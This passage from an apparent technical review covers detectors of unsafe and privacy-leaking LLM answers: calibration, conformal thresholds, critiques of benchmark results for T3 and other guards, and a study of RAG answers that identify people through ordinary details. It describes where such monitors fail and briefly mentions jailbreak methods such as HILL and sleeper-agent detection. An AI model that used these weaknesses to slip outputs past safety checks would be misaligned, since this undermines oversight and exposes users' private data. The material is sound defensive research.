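where π_old is the share of unsafe answers in the training data and π_new the share in live traffic. Take a classifier that was fitted on half unsafe data and gives an answer 0.9, which is odds of 9. If 1% of live answers are unsafe, the new odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, and the corrected probability is 1/12, or about 0.08.

| Output after training on half unsafe data | Corrected, 10% unsafe | Corrected, 1% unsafe | Corrected, 0.1% unsafe |
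|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Detectors are often trained on balanced data. Lek and colleagues, for example, trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. Like the two-density detector of Zafar and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard compares the log-likelihood of the text under an unsafe model and a safe model. It then applies the sigmoid function σ to the difference, which gives the right probability only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

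The correction adds a constant to the log odds, −4.6 when 1% of answers are unsafe. Platt scaling can learn such a constant, but temperature scaling can't, because it only multiplies the log odds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log odds, but can increase or decrease the error in the probability. If an overconfident classifier gives 0.99 on a balanced test set where 0.9 would be right, it is off by 0.09. If 1% of answers are unsafe in deployment, the corrected values are 0.50 and 0.08, a gap of 0.42.

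The developer also has to know the new share of unsafe answers, π. It can be estimated from the share of answers flagged, f, as π = (f − F)/(T − F), where T and F are the detector's true and false positive rates. When unsafe answers are rare, a small error in F can make this estimate badly wrong. With 1% unsafe answers, T = 95% and a live false positive rate of 6%, the detector flags 6.9% of answers. A developer who believes that F is 5% would estimate π at 2.1%, twice the true share. Checking a random sample by hand avoids this problem, but it takes many answers to find a few unsafe ones.

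Correcting the probability can change the decision. Suppose the loss is 20 for a missed unsafe answer, 1 for a wrongly flagged safe answer and 0.2 for a human review. If an answer has probability p of being unsafe, the expected loss is 20p for passing it and 1 − p for flagging it. Abstaining and sending the answer to a reviewer has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.01 and 0.8. The detector should therefore flag the answer at the uncorrected probability of 0.9 but send it to a reviewer at the corrected 0.08.

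### When the content changes

No such formula exists when the answers themselves change. A new topic, a new answering model or a new kind of leak alters what safe and unsafe answers look like, in ways that can't be worked out from the old data. *Shift Happens* also describes a milder case, covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the probability that a given text is unsafe does not. A classifier that computed this probability exactly would stay correct, but a fitted one has to extrapolate wherever it had no training examples.

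A logistic classifier extrapolates with growing confidence. In the earlier example, with safe answers around 0 and unsafe ones around 4, logistic regression on enough balanced data would learn log odds equal to the difference of the two log densities. It would give the remote answer at 12 a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of being safe. A temperature of 2 would raise this only to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Scaling embeddings to length 1 limits the effect, because z then can't exceed ‖w‖ + |b|, but that bound may still allow near certainty.

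Abstaining on probabilities near 0.5 sends answers close to the decision boundary to a reviewer but leaves remote answers to the classifier. The two-density rule can catch the remote answers because it abstains when both densities are low.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without needing a probability. It works with any score that is higher for more suspicious answers, whether the score comes from a density model, a classifier or a retriever. It also needs a calibration set of safe answers that the developer did not use to fit the detector. With 99 safe answers and a target of 5% false flags, the steps are:

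1. Compute the unsafety score of each of the 99 answers.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95 as the threshold, rounding up when the result is not a whole number.
4. Flag a new answer if its score is above the threshold.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a new safe answer is exchangeable with the 99 existing ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 answers are equally likely. Without ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The detector flags it only at ranks 96 to 100, so the probability of flagging it is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, and the argument holds for any distribution of scores.

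This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 answers and a continuous score, the long-run false-flag rate varies between sets according to a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so a developer could easily end up with 3% or 7%. With 999 answers, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. A 1% target needs at least 99 safe answers, because with fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list.

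The guarantee limits false alarms to an average of 5% of safe answers, but it doesn't ensure that the detector catches unsafe ones. A random score would also meet the guarantee, and it would catch only 5% of unsafe answers. The false-alarm rate can also be much higher in some subgroups. If 90% of safe answers are routine and the detector flags 2% of those, it can flag 32% of the rest, such as answers about custody, and still average 5%. The guarantee also fails when traffic shifts, because new safe answers are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

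A developer can instead calibrate on faulty answers, which controls the catch rate but not the false-flag rate. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, did this for unsupported answers on four data sets, with a target catch rate of 95%, and measured rates between 94.5% and 96.5%. The false-flag rate was 0% on one data set, where Sinha had created the faulty answers by swapping answers between questions. On the other three it was 50%, 88% and 100%. A detector that flags every answer meets a catch-rate guarantee, so the guarantee is of little use unless the score separates faulty answers from sound ones.

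### Combining several scores

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, extend the conformal approach to several scores at once. Their detector has a language model answer the same question 20 times and measures how much the answers disagree, on the premise that wrong answers vary more. It combines four scores:

- Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.
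- Alpha semantic entropy does the same with a different grouping method.
- The spectral eigenvalue score is computed from a network in which more similar answers have stronger links.
- Lexical similarity measures the wording that the answers share.

The calibration set consists of questions that the model answers correctly almost every time. For each score, the detector computes a conformal p-value for the new question:

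q = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions).

A small q means few correctly answered questions had a score this suspicious. With 99 calibration scores, flagging when q ≤ 0.05 is the same as using the 95th smallest score as the threshold.

Testing four scores separately at 10% would cause too many false alarms, about 34% if the scores were independent. The detector therefore uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that allows for dependent scores. It sorts the four p-values and flags the question if, for any j from 1 to 4, the j-th smallest is at most

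[α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4))] · j/4.

α is the target false-alarm rate, and ε allows for the limited size of the calibration set. With α = 10% and ε close to zero, the four cut-offs are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Either one very unusual score or four moderately unusual ones is enough to trigger a flag.

In theory, a large enough calibration set keeps the false-alarm rate below α with high probability. The published results lack this guarantee because, as the three researchers acknowledge, their 1,000 calibration questions were too few. They instead chose the factor in square brackets by experiment to reach a 10% false-alarm rate.

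At that setting, the combined detector caught 57–71% of the questions prone to wrong answers in CoQA (conversational questions) and 82–91% in TriviaQA (trivia questions). Across four open models and the two data sets, it had the best AUROC in six of the eight combinations and the best catch rate in three. Its main benefit was protection against picking a bad score. With the model DeepSeek-v2-Lite, lexical similarity was the best score on CoQA, catching 73%, but the worst on TriviaQA, catching 45%. The combined detector caught 68% on CoQA and 91% on TriviaQA.

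These experiments did not test a RAG system, where consistency is a poor sign of safety. If a model copied the same client's details from a retrieved file in all 20 sampled answers, the disagreement score would be low and the answer would pass.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues against using classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs at all. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate them, and it may confidently label an airplane as a cat or dog if the picture has some of those features. Low confidence means no label clearly fits best, which is different from the input being unlike the training data.

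One test used a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples, the model also accepted more than 95% of examples from the SNLI data set and more than 92% from QNLI. Confidence was therefore almost useless for telling the data sets apart. However, SNLI poses the same task as Multi-NLI, so many of the confident predictions on SNLI may have been correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) criticises this kind of evaluation for ignoring whether the monitored model makes errors on the unfamiliar inputs.

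The problem remains when distance in the classifier's internal features replaces confidence as the score. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance on these features had an AUROC of 0.537. In larger experiments, choosing the most useful features raised detection by more than 10 points on average, but this required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features that worked for one set did worse on others.

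Guard models can rely on the wrong features too. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe questions, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. It did not change for ShieldGemma, which has a separate prompt for judging answers.

Li, Lu and colleagues also criticise density models, because the density of familiar data does not determine how likely an input is to come from somewhere else. When they deliberately worsened a Gaussian mixture's fit to familiar images, its detection of unfamiliar ones improved. Benchmark construction can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted one of the classifier's own training classes as unfamiliar, and fixing this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.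 The paper presents this as a separate problem from the conceptual one.

An answer check is meant to find unsafe answers, but unfamiliar answers are often harmless. A policy defines which answers are unsafe, so a classifier trained on examples of both safe and unsafe answers learns the distinction the check needs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that supervised detectors tend to beat unsupervised ones when complete and relevant labelled data are available.

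Li, Lu and colleagues accept part of this reply, agreeing that adding a class for "anything else" can work if its training examples resemble what the detector will meet. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. *AP-OOD* (2026) likewise says that examples of unfamiliar text can improve a detector but that fully representative ones are hard to find.

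A classifier's reliability depends on how well its unsafe training examples cover the unsafe answers that occur in practice. Zafar and colleagues relied on unsafe medical examples written by three language models. A classifier could confidently label a leak as safe if it is of a kind that those models never wrote. It could also label a borderline-safe answer as unsafe, and how often that happens would have to be measured.

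## Benchmark experiments on whether unsafe text looks unusual

One-class detectors work only if unsafe text looks unusual compared with their reference set. Researchers tested this premise on public benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 and got AUROCs from 0.22 to 0.99. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in the safe texts they used for comparison.

### T3 on toxic posts and attack prompts

The best results come from Ganguly and colleagues, who presented T3 at ICLR 2026. They fitted it to about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions for chatbots, and tested it on 18 benchmarks. In most tests, the unsafe items came from the benchmark and the safe ones from a held-out part of those three collections. The methods compared with T3 included standard out-of-distribution scores, guard models such as DuoGuard and Llama Guard, and commercial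 services such as Perspective, which rates the toxicity of comments. The table gives some of the results for the version of T3 that ends in a one-class SVM.

| Benchmark | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR95 | DuoGuard FPR95 | Perspective FPR95 | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 75.2% | 51.7% | 0.726 |
| Davidson (hateful posts) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 61.7% | 10.7% | 0.629 |
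| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 67.4% | 14.1% | 0.623 |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 93.3% | 95.6% | 0.272 |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 80.6% | 84.3% | 0.252 |
| XSTest (contrasting prompts) | 0.580 | 87.6% | 78.1% | 73.8% | 0.229 |

The paper's main comparison is between T3 and DuoGuard, which it treats as the best baseline on OffensEval and Davidson. But Perspective did better than DuoGuard on both datasets, and it also beat T3 on CivilComments. On Davidson, T3's advantage is almost eighteenfold over DuoGuard but about threefold over Perspective, its closest rival. DuoGuard ranked prompts much better than T3 on two other datasets, with AUROCs of 0.853 on BeaverTails and 0.842 on XSTest.

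The scoring also put some guard models at a disadvantage. Llama Guard normally outputs a label, and the researchers converted each label to a fixed score. With so few distinct scores, a threshold often can't reach the 95% target without letting everything through, which makes FPR95 100%. They report this figure for Llama Guard on all six toxicity benchmarks. Using the probability behind the label instead lowered it to between 49% and 83%.

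T3's results depend on its encoders too. With a single larger encoder of 4 billion parameters, its FPR95 on OffensEval was 41.1%.

The FPR95 figures also seem to be miscalculated. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts. But on OR-Bench, which has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3's reported values of 22.17% and 25.17% equal 133/600 and 151/600, and neither matches a whole number of prompts out of 1,500. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the reported 4.35% is 2/46. The calculation seems to have swapped the classes, so that these figures give the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe prompts pass.

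If the same calculation produced the toxicity results, T3 missed 2.0% of the OffensEval posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts. That would still be an excellent result, but the false-alarm rate would be 5%, not 2.0%. Swapping the classes doesn't affect AUROC as long as the scores are reversed too.

### Harm, source and genre

OffensEval and Davidson consist of social media posts, while T3's safe texts are instructions to a chatbot. The two groups differ in source, genre and purpose as well as harmfulness, so a detector could do well just by recognising social media posts. Including harmless posts from the same sites would show whether this is happening, but the toxicity tests don't have any.

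Embeddings pick up differences in subject matter. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the safe set and texts about philosophy, literature or cooking as the outliers, nearly every method separated the two almost perfectly.

The tests on specialist subjects have the same weakness. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about coding and human resources. But the safe prompts were general instructions, so a harmless question about sick pay might have looked just as unusual.

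For the language test, the researchers fitted T3 to 30,000 OpenAssistant prompts and tested it on toxic prompts in 14 languages. Its AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.825 in Russian to 0.992 in French. T3 did as well in English as in Korean or Turkish, so an unfamiliar language can't be the only thing it detected. But the test didn't compare each language's toxic prompts with harmless ones in the same language, so it doesn't show how often T3 would flag a harmless Korean prompt.

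The test on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or if it was written in an adversarial style, even when its content was harmless. T3 had an AUROC of 0.888 on the human-labelled part of the collection.

Two of T3's tests do control for source. One uses OR-Bench, which collects toxic prompts and harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake. T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, level with DuoGuard's 0.931 and ahead of Llama Guard's 0.891. A Gaussian mixture fitted directly to embeddings had 0.753. This supports the premise, because toxic prompts stood out even within one benchmark. However, the researchers had refitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The result therefore doesn't show how often the general-purpose version would refuse such prompts, which a developer worried about over-refusal would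 want to know.

The other controlled test uses HH-RLHF, a data set of paired chatbot replies in which a person chose the better one. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because many chosen replies contain profanity and the two replies in a pair often differ by only a few words, with cosine similarities above 0.95. A rejected reply may also just be less helpful. Even so, this is the only one of T3's accuracy tests that scores answers rather than prompts or posts. The researchers also ran T3 on text while a model was generating it, but they measured only the extra running time (1.5–6%).

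Another test used HILL, an attack that rewrites a harmful request as an innocent-looking question from a student. T3 detected these prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, which suggests that it can detect more than crude attacks. However, the test had only 46 HILL prompts, all produced by one method, and their shared style may have made them easy to recognise.

Mahalanobis distance is a more direct test than T3 of whether unsafe text looks unusual, because it measures only how far a prompt lies from the safe ones. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73 on the six toxicity benchmarks. On five of the six attack benchmarks it was below 0.5, with a low of 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, which means that harmful requests in those five were usually closer to the centre of safe text than the safe prompts were. This is probably because a plain harmful request is a short instruction, much like a typical Alpaca prompt,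 while the safe collections also contain long and odd prompts.

T3 nevertheless ranked AdvBench prompts well. Its density feature may have been unusually high for prompts near the centre, or similar harmful prompts may have clustered in the test batch. Clustering can't explain all of T3's results, since precision and density alone had AUROCs of 0.949–0.967 on four sets of toxic text. However, that test didn't include AdvBench.

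### Safe and unsafe answers to the same question

A stricter test compares safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) applies this test to a simple one-class score. The score is the cosine similarity between a new answer's embedding and a "safe prototype", which is the average embedding of known safe answers. A 2025 detector for sleeper agents (models with hidden behaviour that a trigger activates) relies on this score.

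The study used three public data sets. It kept only the BeaverTails questions that had both safe and unsafe answers, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe. People had labelled both of these sets. A panel of language models labelled the third, Aegis 2.0, and its safe and unsafe answers were not matched by question, so Kadadekar treats it as secondary evidence. All answers to a question went into the same training, validation or test set. Two of the four encoders were standard sentence encoders, and the other two averaged the hidden states of small Qwen models. The ranges below cover all four encoders.

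| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Answer length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Opens with a refusal phrase | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| Twelve style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe mean minus unsafe mean | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

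The safe prototype performed close to chance on the first two data sets and tended to rank unsafe answers above safe ones on the third. A classifier using only surface features such as length, punctuation and capital letters beat it in all 12 combinations of data set and encoder. The embeddings still contained useful information, because subtracting the mean unsafe embedding from the mean safe embedding gave a direction that ranked answers better than chance every time. With one of the sentence encoders, the prototype ranked the safe answer first in 48.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, compared with 73.1% for the difference of means.

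The geometry explains how the ranking can reverse. Every embedding has length 1, so the mean of a group is long when its embeddings point in similar directions and short when they spread out. If μ_s and μ_u are the safe and unsafe means and θ is the angle between them, the average similarity to the safe prototype is ‖μ_s‖ for safe answers and ‖μ_u‖ cos θ for unsafe ones. Suppose ‖μ_s‖ = 0.50, ‖μ_u‖ = 0.60 and cos θ = 0.95. The average similarity is then 0.57 for unsafe answers and only 0.50 for safe ones. In the real data, cos θ was between 0.825 and 0.999, and the unsafe mean was often longer than the safe mean. Detecting this reversal requires unsafe examples, because μ_u can't be estimated from safe ones.

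An unsafe reference fixes the direction of the score but doesn't make it accurate enough for a filter. With a threshold set to catch 95% of unsafe answers, the difference of means wrongly flagged 74–85% of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF and more than 90% on BeaverTails. The prototype wrongly flagged 94–96% of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF and 92–96% on BeaverTails.

Kadadekar also tested whether unlabelled answers could serve as the reference. If a share π of them is unsafe, their mean is μ_m = (1 − π)μ_s + πμ_u, and so

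μ_s − μ_m = π(μ_s − μ_u).

The direction is right, but its length shrinks as π, the unsafe share of the reference answers, falls. When 5% of the reference answers were unsafe, the signal was a twentieth of the gap between the classes, while the means of the safe answers in the two samples differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times that gap. AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56. Using between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe answers to other questions recovered most of the lost performance. Ordinary traffic used as the reference would probably contain an even smaller share of unsafe answers.

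On the study's full data sets, before matching, a score based only on the question predicted whether the answer was unsafe with an AUROC of 0.68–0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74–0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF. After matching, the AUROC fell to 0.52–0.55 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. An answer check can therefore score well on a benchmark without matched questions by recognising risky topics.

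Performance also fell on transfer to another data set. The difference of means stayed above chance in all 24 transfers, but its AUROCs were only 0.532–0.698. The prototype's AUROCs ranged from 0.253 to 0.544.

These results concern similarity to a single mean. Kadadekar explicitly doesn't extend them to Gaussian mixtures, support vector machines or other density models.

### One-class scores on hidden states

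Density models did much better in experiments on the answering model's hidden states. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden state at the last token of the model's reply. They argue that these states have a simpler structure than their high dimensionality suggests, because similar texts activate many of the same features.

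To find these features they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. A typical one turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384, of which only about 100 were non-zero for any given text. Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, then works as follows:

1. Sort the safe examples into clusters by their features, and compute the centre of each cluster.
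2. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the safe examples.
3. Assign a new text to its nearest cluster.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the text's kept features and the cluster centre. A higher total is more suspicious.

The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster and adjusts the autoencoder slightly to match. Its score is the adjusted autoencoder's error in reconstructing the hidden state.

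The experiments tested both on six models, from Qwen2 1.5B to Gemma 4 26B. Each model's safe set had about 206,000 examples, drawn from general tasks and the safe parts of the evaluation benchmarks. The unsafe data came from BeaverTails, the hate-speech set ToxiGen, and HarmBench attacks made by eight methods. The table covers the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, and its last column shows the share of unsafe items caught at a 5% false positive rate.

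| Method | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.856–0.937 | 26–68% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896–0.919 | 45–72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.843–0.914 | 41–64% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.861–0.942 | 38–73% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829–0.886 | 19–69% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.389–0.665 | 2–12% |
| CVDD | 0.665–0.712 | 35–43% |
| Linear classifier with unsafe labels | 0.972–0.993 | 91–96% |

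Deep SVDD and CVDD, two neural one-class methods that learn their own representation of safe data, both did badly. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every method that used no unsafe labels had an AUROC below 0.80.

The older density scores came close to the new detectors. Averaged over the five larger models, AUROC was 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture, 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA. The evidence that locality helps is mixed. Choosing FreqMask-KM's features separately for each cluster, which makes the method more local, lowered its average AUROC to 0.790. Compared with using all the features, restricting them made almost no difference on two of the larger models and a small difference on a third, but raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.090 on Gemma.

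Another problem is that the labels seem to come from the benchmark items, not from the replies each model wrote. Models trained to be safe refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal is a safe answer. If these refusals were labelled unsafe, some of the detectors' accuracy may have come from recognising refusals or harmful questions.

To test the effect of new harmless text, Chen and colleagues also added two kinds of data missing from the safe set: HellaSwag, which asks a model to complete everyday descriptions, and helpful conversations from HH-RLHF. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means the method usually scored harmless items, including the new text, as more unusual than unsafe ones.

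Rescaling the scores in each cluster, using a labelled sample of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, largely fixed this. AUROC for the two new detectors rose to between 0.962 and 0.990. Rescaling works because the two kinds of data tended to fall in different clusters. On every model, the few clusters that held half of the unsafe items had no overlap with those that held half of the new harmless ones. But the test data came from the same sources as the sample, so the result doesn't show that the correction would still work if the data changed again. Even 1% of the unsafe data meant more than 600 labelled examples on Llama 3 8B, where one cluster alone contained 60,372 unsafe items.

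### Scoring the question and answer together

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores a prompt and its response together because a disguised prompt can look harmless until a model answers it. It creates synthetic examples of the categories it should recognise, so it needs no collected training data, and it outputs an adjustable probability. On the TrustLLM, OR-Bench and AdvBench benchmarks, it raised the F1 score by up to 6.3 points over earlier methods, from 0.871 to 0.934. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught.

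Tint attributes the improvement to the response. This is plausible, since a reply can reveal how a model interpreted an ambiguous request, and a refusal suggests that the model detected a problem. However, the 6.3-point improvement is over other complete methods, so it also reflects PROOD's synthetic data and classifier. Running PROOD with and without the response would isolate what the response adds.

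Kadadekar's matched data offer a partial check, although with a different score, which is an answer's similarity to the safe mean minus its similarity to the unsafe mean. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score's AUROC was 0.67–0.74 for the answer alone and 0.62–0.71 for the question and answer together. Both answers in a pair had the same question, so including it only diluted the signal. In live traffic, the question would carry some information about risk, but including it would also make safe answers on sensitive subjects score as less safe.

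### Where the results conflict

All three of the larger studies use BeaverTails, but in different ways. Ganguly and colleagues compare its harmful questions with general instructions, Kadadekar compares its safe and unsafe answers to the same questions, and Chen and colleagues feed its items to a model and score the model's state after it replies. Comparing the main results shows how much the choice of safe text matters.

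| Study | Safe text used for comparison | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | General instructions | T3 with an SVM, toxicity and attack sets | 0.58–0.99 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | General instructions | Mahalanobis distance, same sets | 0.22–0.73 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Preferred replies to the same prompts | All methods | About 0.5 |
| Kadadekar | Safe answers to the same questions | Similarity to safe prototype | 0.46–0.55 |
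| Chen and colleagues | General tasks and safe benchmark items | FreqMask-KM, all six models | 0.76–0.94 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, plus two new harmless sources | FreqMask-KM, all six models | 0.27–0.75 |

Detectors generally did worse when the safe text was closer in subject to the unsafe text, or came from a source they had not seen. The main exception is OR-Bench, where the researchers had refitted T3 to safe prompts from the benchmark itself. This suggests that a one-class detector needs safe examples from the application it will be used in, including ones close in subject to unsafe text.

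The choice of representation probably matters too. A linear classifier trained with unsafe labels had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the hidden states used by Chen and colleagues but at most 0.70 on Kadadekar's matched BeaverTails answers, so the matched task is harder even with unsafe examples. Both studies used hidden states from language models, but Kadadekar's models were given only the text of an answer that another system had written. In Chen and colleagues' study, each model was given the question and generated the reply, so its final state could carry information about both. Some of that study's advantage may therefore come from the question, which was also enough for Kadadekar's question-only score to do well before matching.

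The effect of the score type is harder to judge. Mahalanobis distance and mixtures account for the shape of the safe data, which a single mean ignores, and they may do better than the prototype on matched answers. But Mahalanobis distance ranked most of T3's attack prompts backwards, so modelling the shape doesn't always prevent a reversal.

An experiment would separate these explanations if it fitted density models and T3 to Kadadekar's matched answers and scored the test answers one at a time. None of the three studies did this, and none tested answers from a RAG system. A leaking answer and a safe answer drawn from the same file would be more like one of Kadadekar's pairs than like a hateful post paired with a cooking instruction.

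## A controlled test on private details in RAG answers

In May 2026, Zafar and colleagues tested one-class detectors on professional-sounding answers that identify someone through ordinary details, a kind of unsafe answer that the larger benchmark studies left out. They created safe and leaking answers in medicine, finance and law, then added safe answers meant to resemble the leaks. Their baseline detector separated ordinary safe answers from leaks almost perfectly in medicine and finance, but in all three fields it flagged more than three-quarters of the safe lookalikes. A second detector did far better on the lookalikes, though the reasons are less clear than they appear from the headline figures.

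### How ordinary details identify someone

Suppose a lawyer asks a RAG system how courts divide parenting time. The answer explains the general rule, then mentions a similar case involving a 52-year-old litigator from Omaha, a mother of two who recently filed for custody. Each of these details reduces the number of people who fit the description, even though none of them is secret.

Some invented figures show how fast this happens. In a city of 500,000 people, if one resident in 160 is a woman of 52, about 3,100 people fit. If one in 300 of those is a litigator, about ten remain, and if a third of those have two children, three or four do. A recent custody filing probably leaves one. (The calculation treats the details as independent, which real ones rarely are.)

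Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers. A filter could look for known combinations of them. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which describes a tool for hiding personal details in conversations with language models, covers ten but acknowledges that no finite set of rules can cover every combination.

Some combinations also require the reader to draw an inference. In an example from *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a guest asks an accommodation provider for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and carbohydrate counts in grams. Together the requests suggest diabetes, which the guest never mentions. As with the litigator, no single phrase reveals the private detail, though here it is a medical condition rather than a name.

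### Safe answers, leaks and lookalikes

The safe answers came from public sources. Finance had 42,405 records, 80% of which came from the forum Money Stack Exchange. Law had 34,065 records. About three-quarters came from Law Stack Exchange, and the rest came from exam questions, Australian legal questions and summaries of EU law. Medicine drew on reference material, case vignettes and conversations.

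Three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, wrote the leaks used for training. Finance and law each had 58,500, somewhat more than medicine. For each record, the researchers drew a random specification with four parts:

- Two to four quasi-identifiers, from eight classes. Age, occupation, location, employer and family appear in every field. The other three vary, and in law they include the type of matter and the person's role in the proceedings.
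- One of six framings, such as a case discussion or a referral.
- The position of the details, which could open the answer or be spread through it.
- The style of leak. Most records state the details plainly, but some paraphrase them, bury them in distracting material or change the writing style.

A program then rejected any record with a direct identifier, such as a name, an account number or a court docket number. The paraphrased leaks were the hardest to produce because the prompt banned the obvious words. Only 20–40% of these attempts passed the check.

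A fourth model, Yi-1.5-9B, generated 2,000 leaks per field for testing only. If the detector had learned only patterns specific to the three training models, it should do worse on Yi's leaks.

The lookalikes are borderline-safe answers, which are safe but written in the style of the unsafe class. They come in five kinds:

- Population statistics describe a group, such as adults aged 50–70, and no individual.
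- Guideline quotations give long passages from public authorities.
- Second-person education instructs the reader as "you".
- Anonymised case reports tell the story of a case without any identifying details.
- Empathetic deflections respond in a consultative tone and redirect the person.

Mistral wrote 4,000 borderline-safe answers per field for training, and Phi-3 wrote 1,000 per field for testing. Using different models was meant to stop a detector from passing the test by recognising one model's prose.

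### Results on the three tests

Zafar and colleagues compared two complete detectors. The baseline fits one Gaussian mixture to the public answers, its only safe text, and another to leaks. The recommended version, called the augmented SVM below, uses two one-class SVMs and adds Mistral's 4,000 borderline-safe answers to the safe training data. Both detectors join the embeddings of the three encoders that T3 uses, subtract the safe score from the unsafe score, and abstain when an answer fits neither model.

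The ordinary test pairs leaks with public safe answers. The borderline test keeps the leaks but replaces the public answers with Phi-3's lookalikes. The third test pairs Yi's leaks with the public answers. At the default threshold, a detector flags any answer that scores higher under the unsafe model than under the safe one.

| Test and measure | Detector | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
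| Ordinary, AUROC | Mixture | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| | Augmented SVM | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.971 |
| Ordinary, FPR95 | Mixture | 2.7% | 10.6% | 42.2% |
| | Augmented SVM | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18.5% |
| Borderline, AUROC | Mixture | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| | Augmented SVM | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.930 |
| Borderline, FPR95 | Mixture | 77.6% | 74.2% | 85.3% |
| | Augmented SVM | 22.8% | 21.8% | 41.0% |
| Borderline, flagged at default threshold | Mixture | 86.7% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
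| | Augmented SVM | 2.4% | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| Leaks caught at default threshold | Mixture | 98.0% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| | Augmented SVM | 80.2% | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| Held-out generator, AUROC | Augmented SVM | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.958 |
| Abstentions on borderline answers | Mixture | 31.6% | 27.5% | 4.6% |
| | Augmented SVM | 10.7% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

In medicine, the two detectors perform almost equally well on the ordinary test, so a team that ran only that test might have deployed the mixture. But on borderline answers, the mixture has to flag 77.6% of safe text to catch 95% of leaks.

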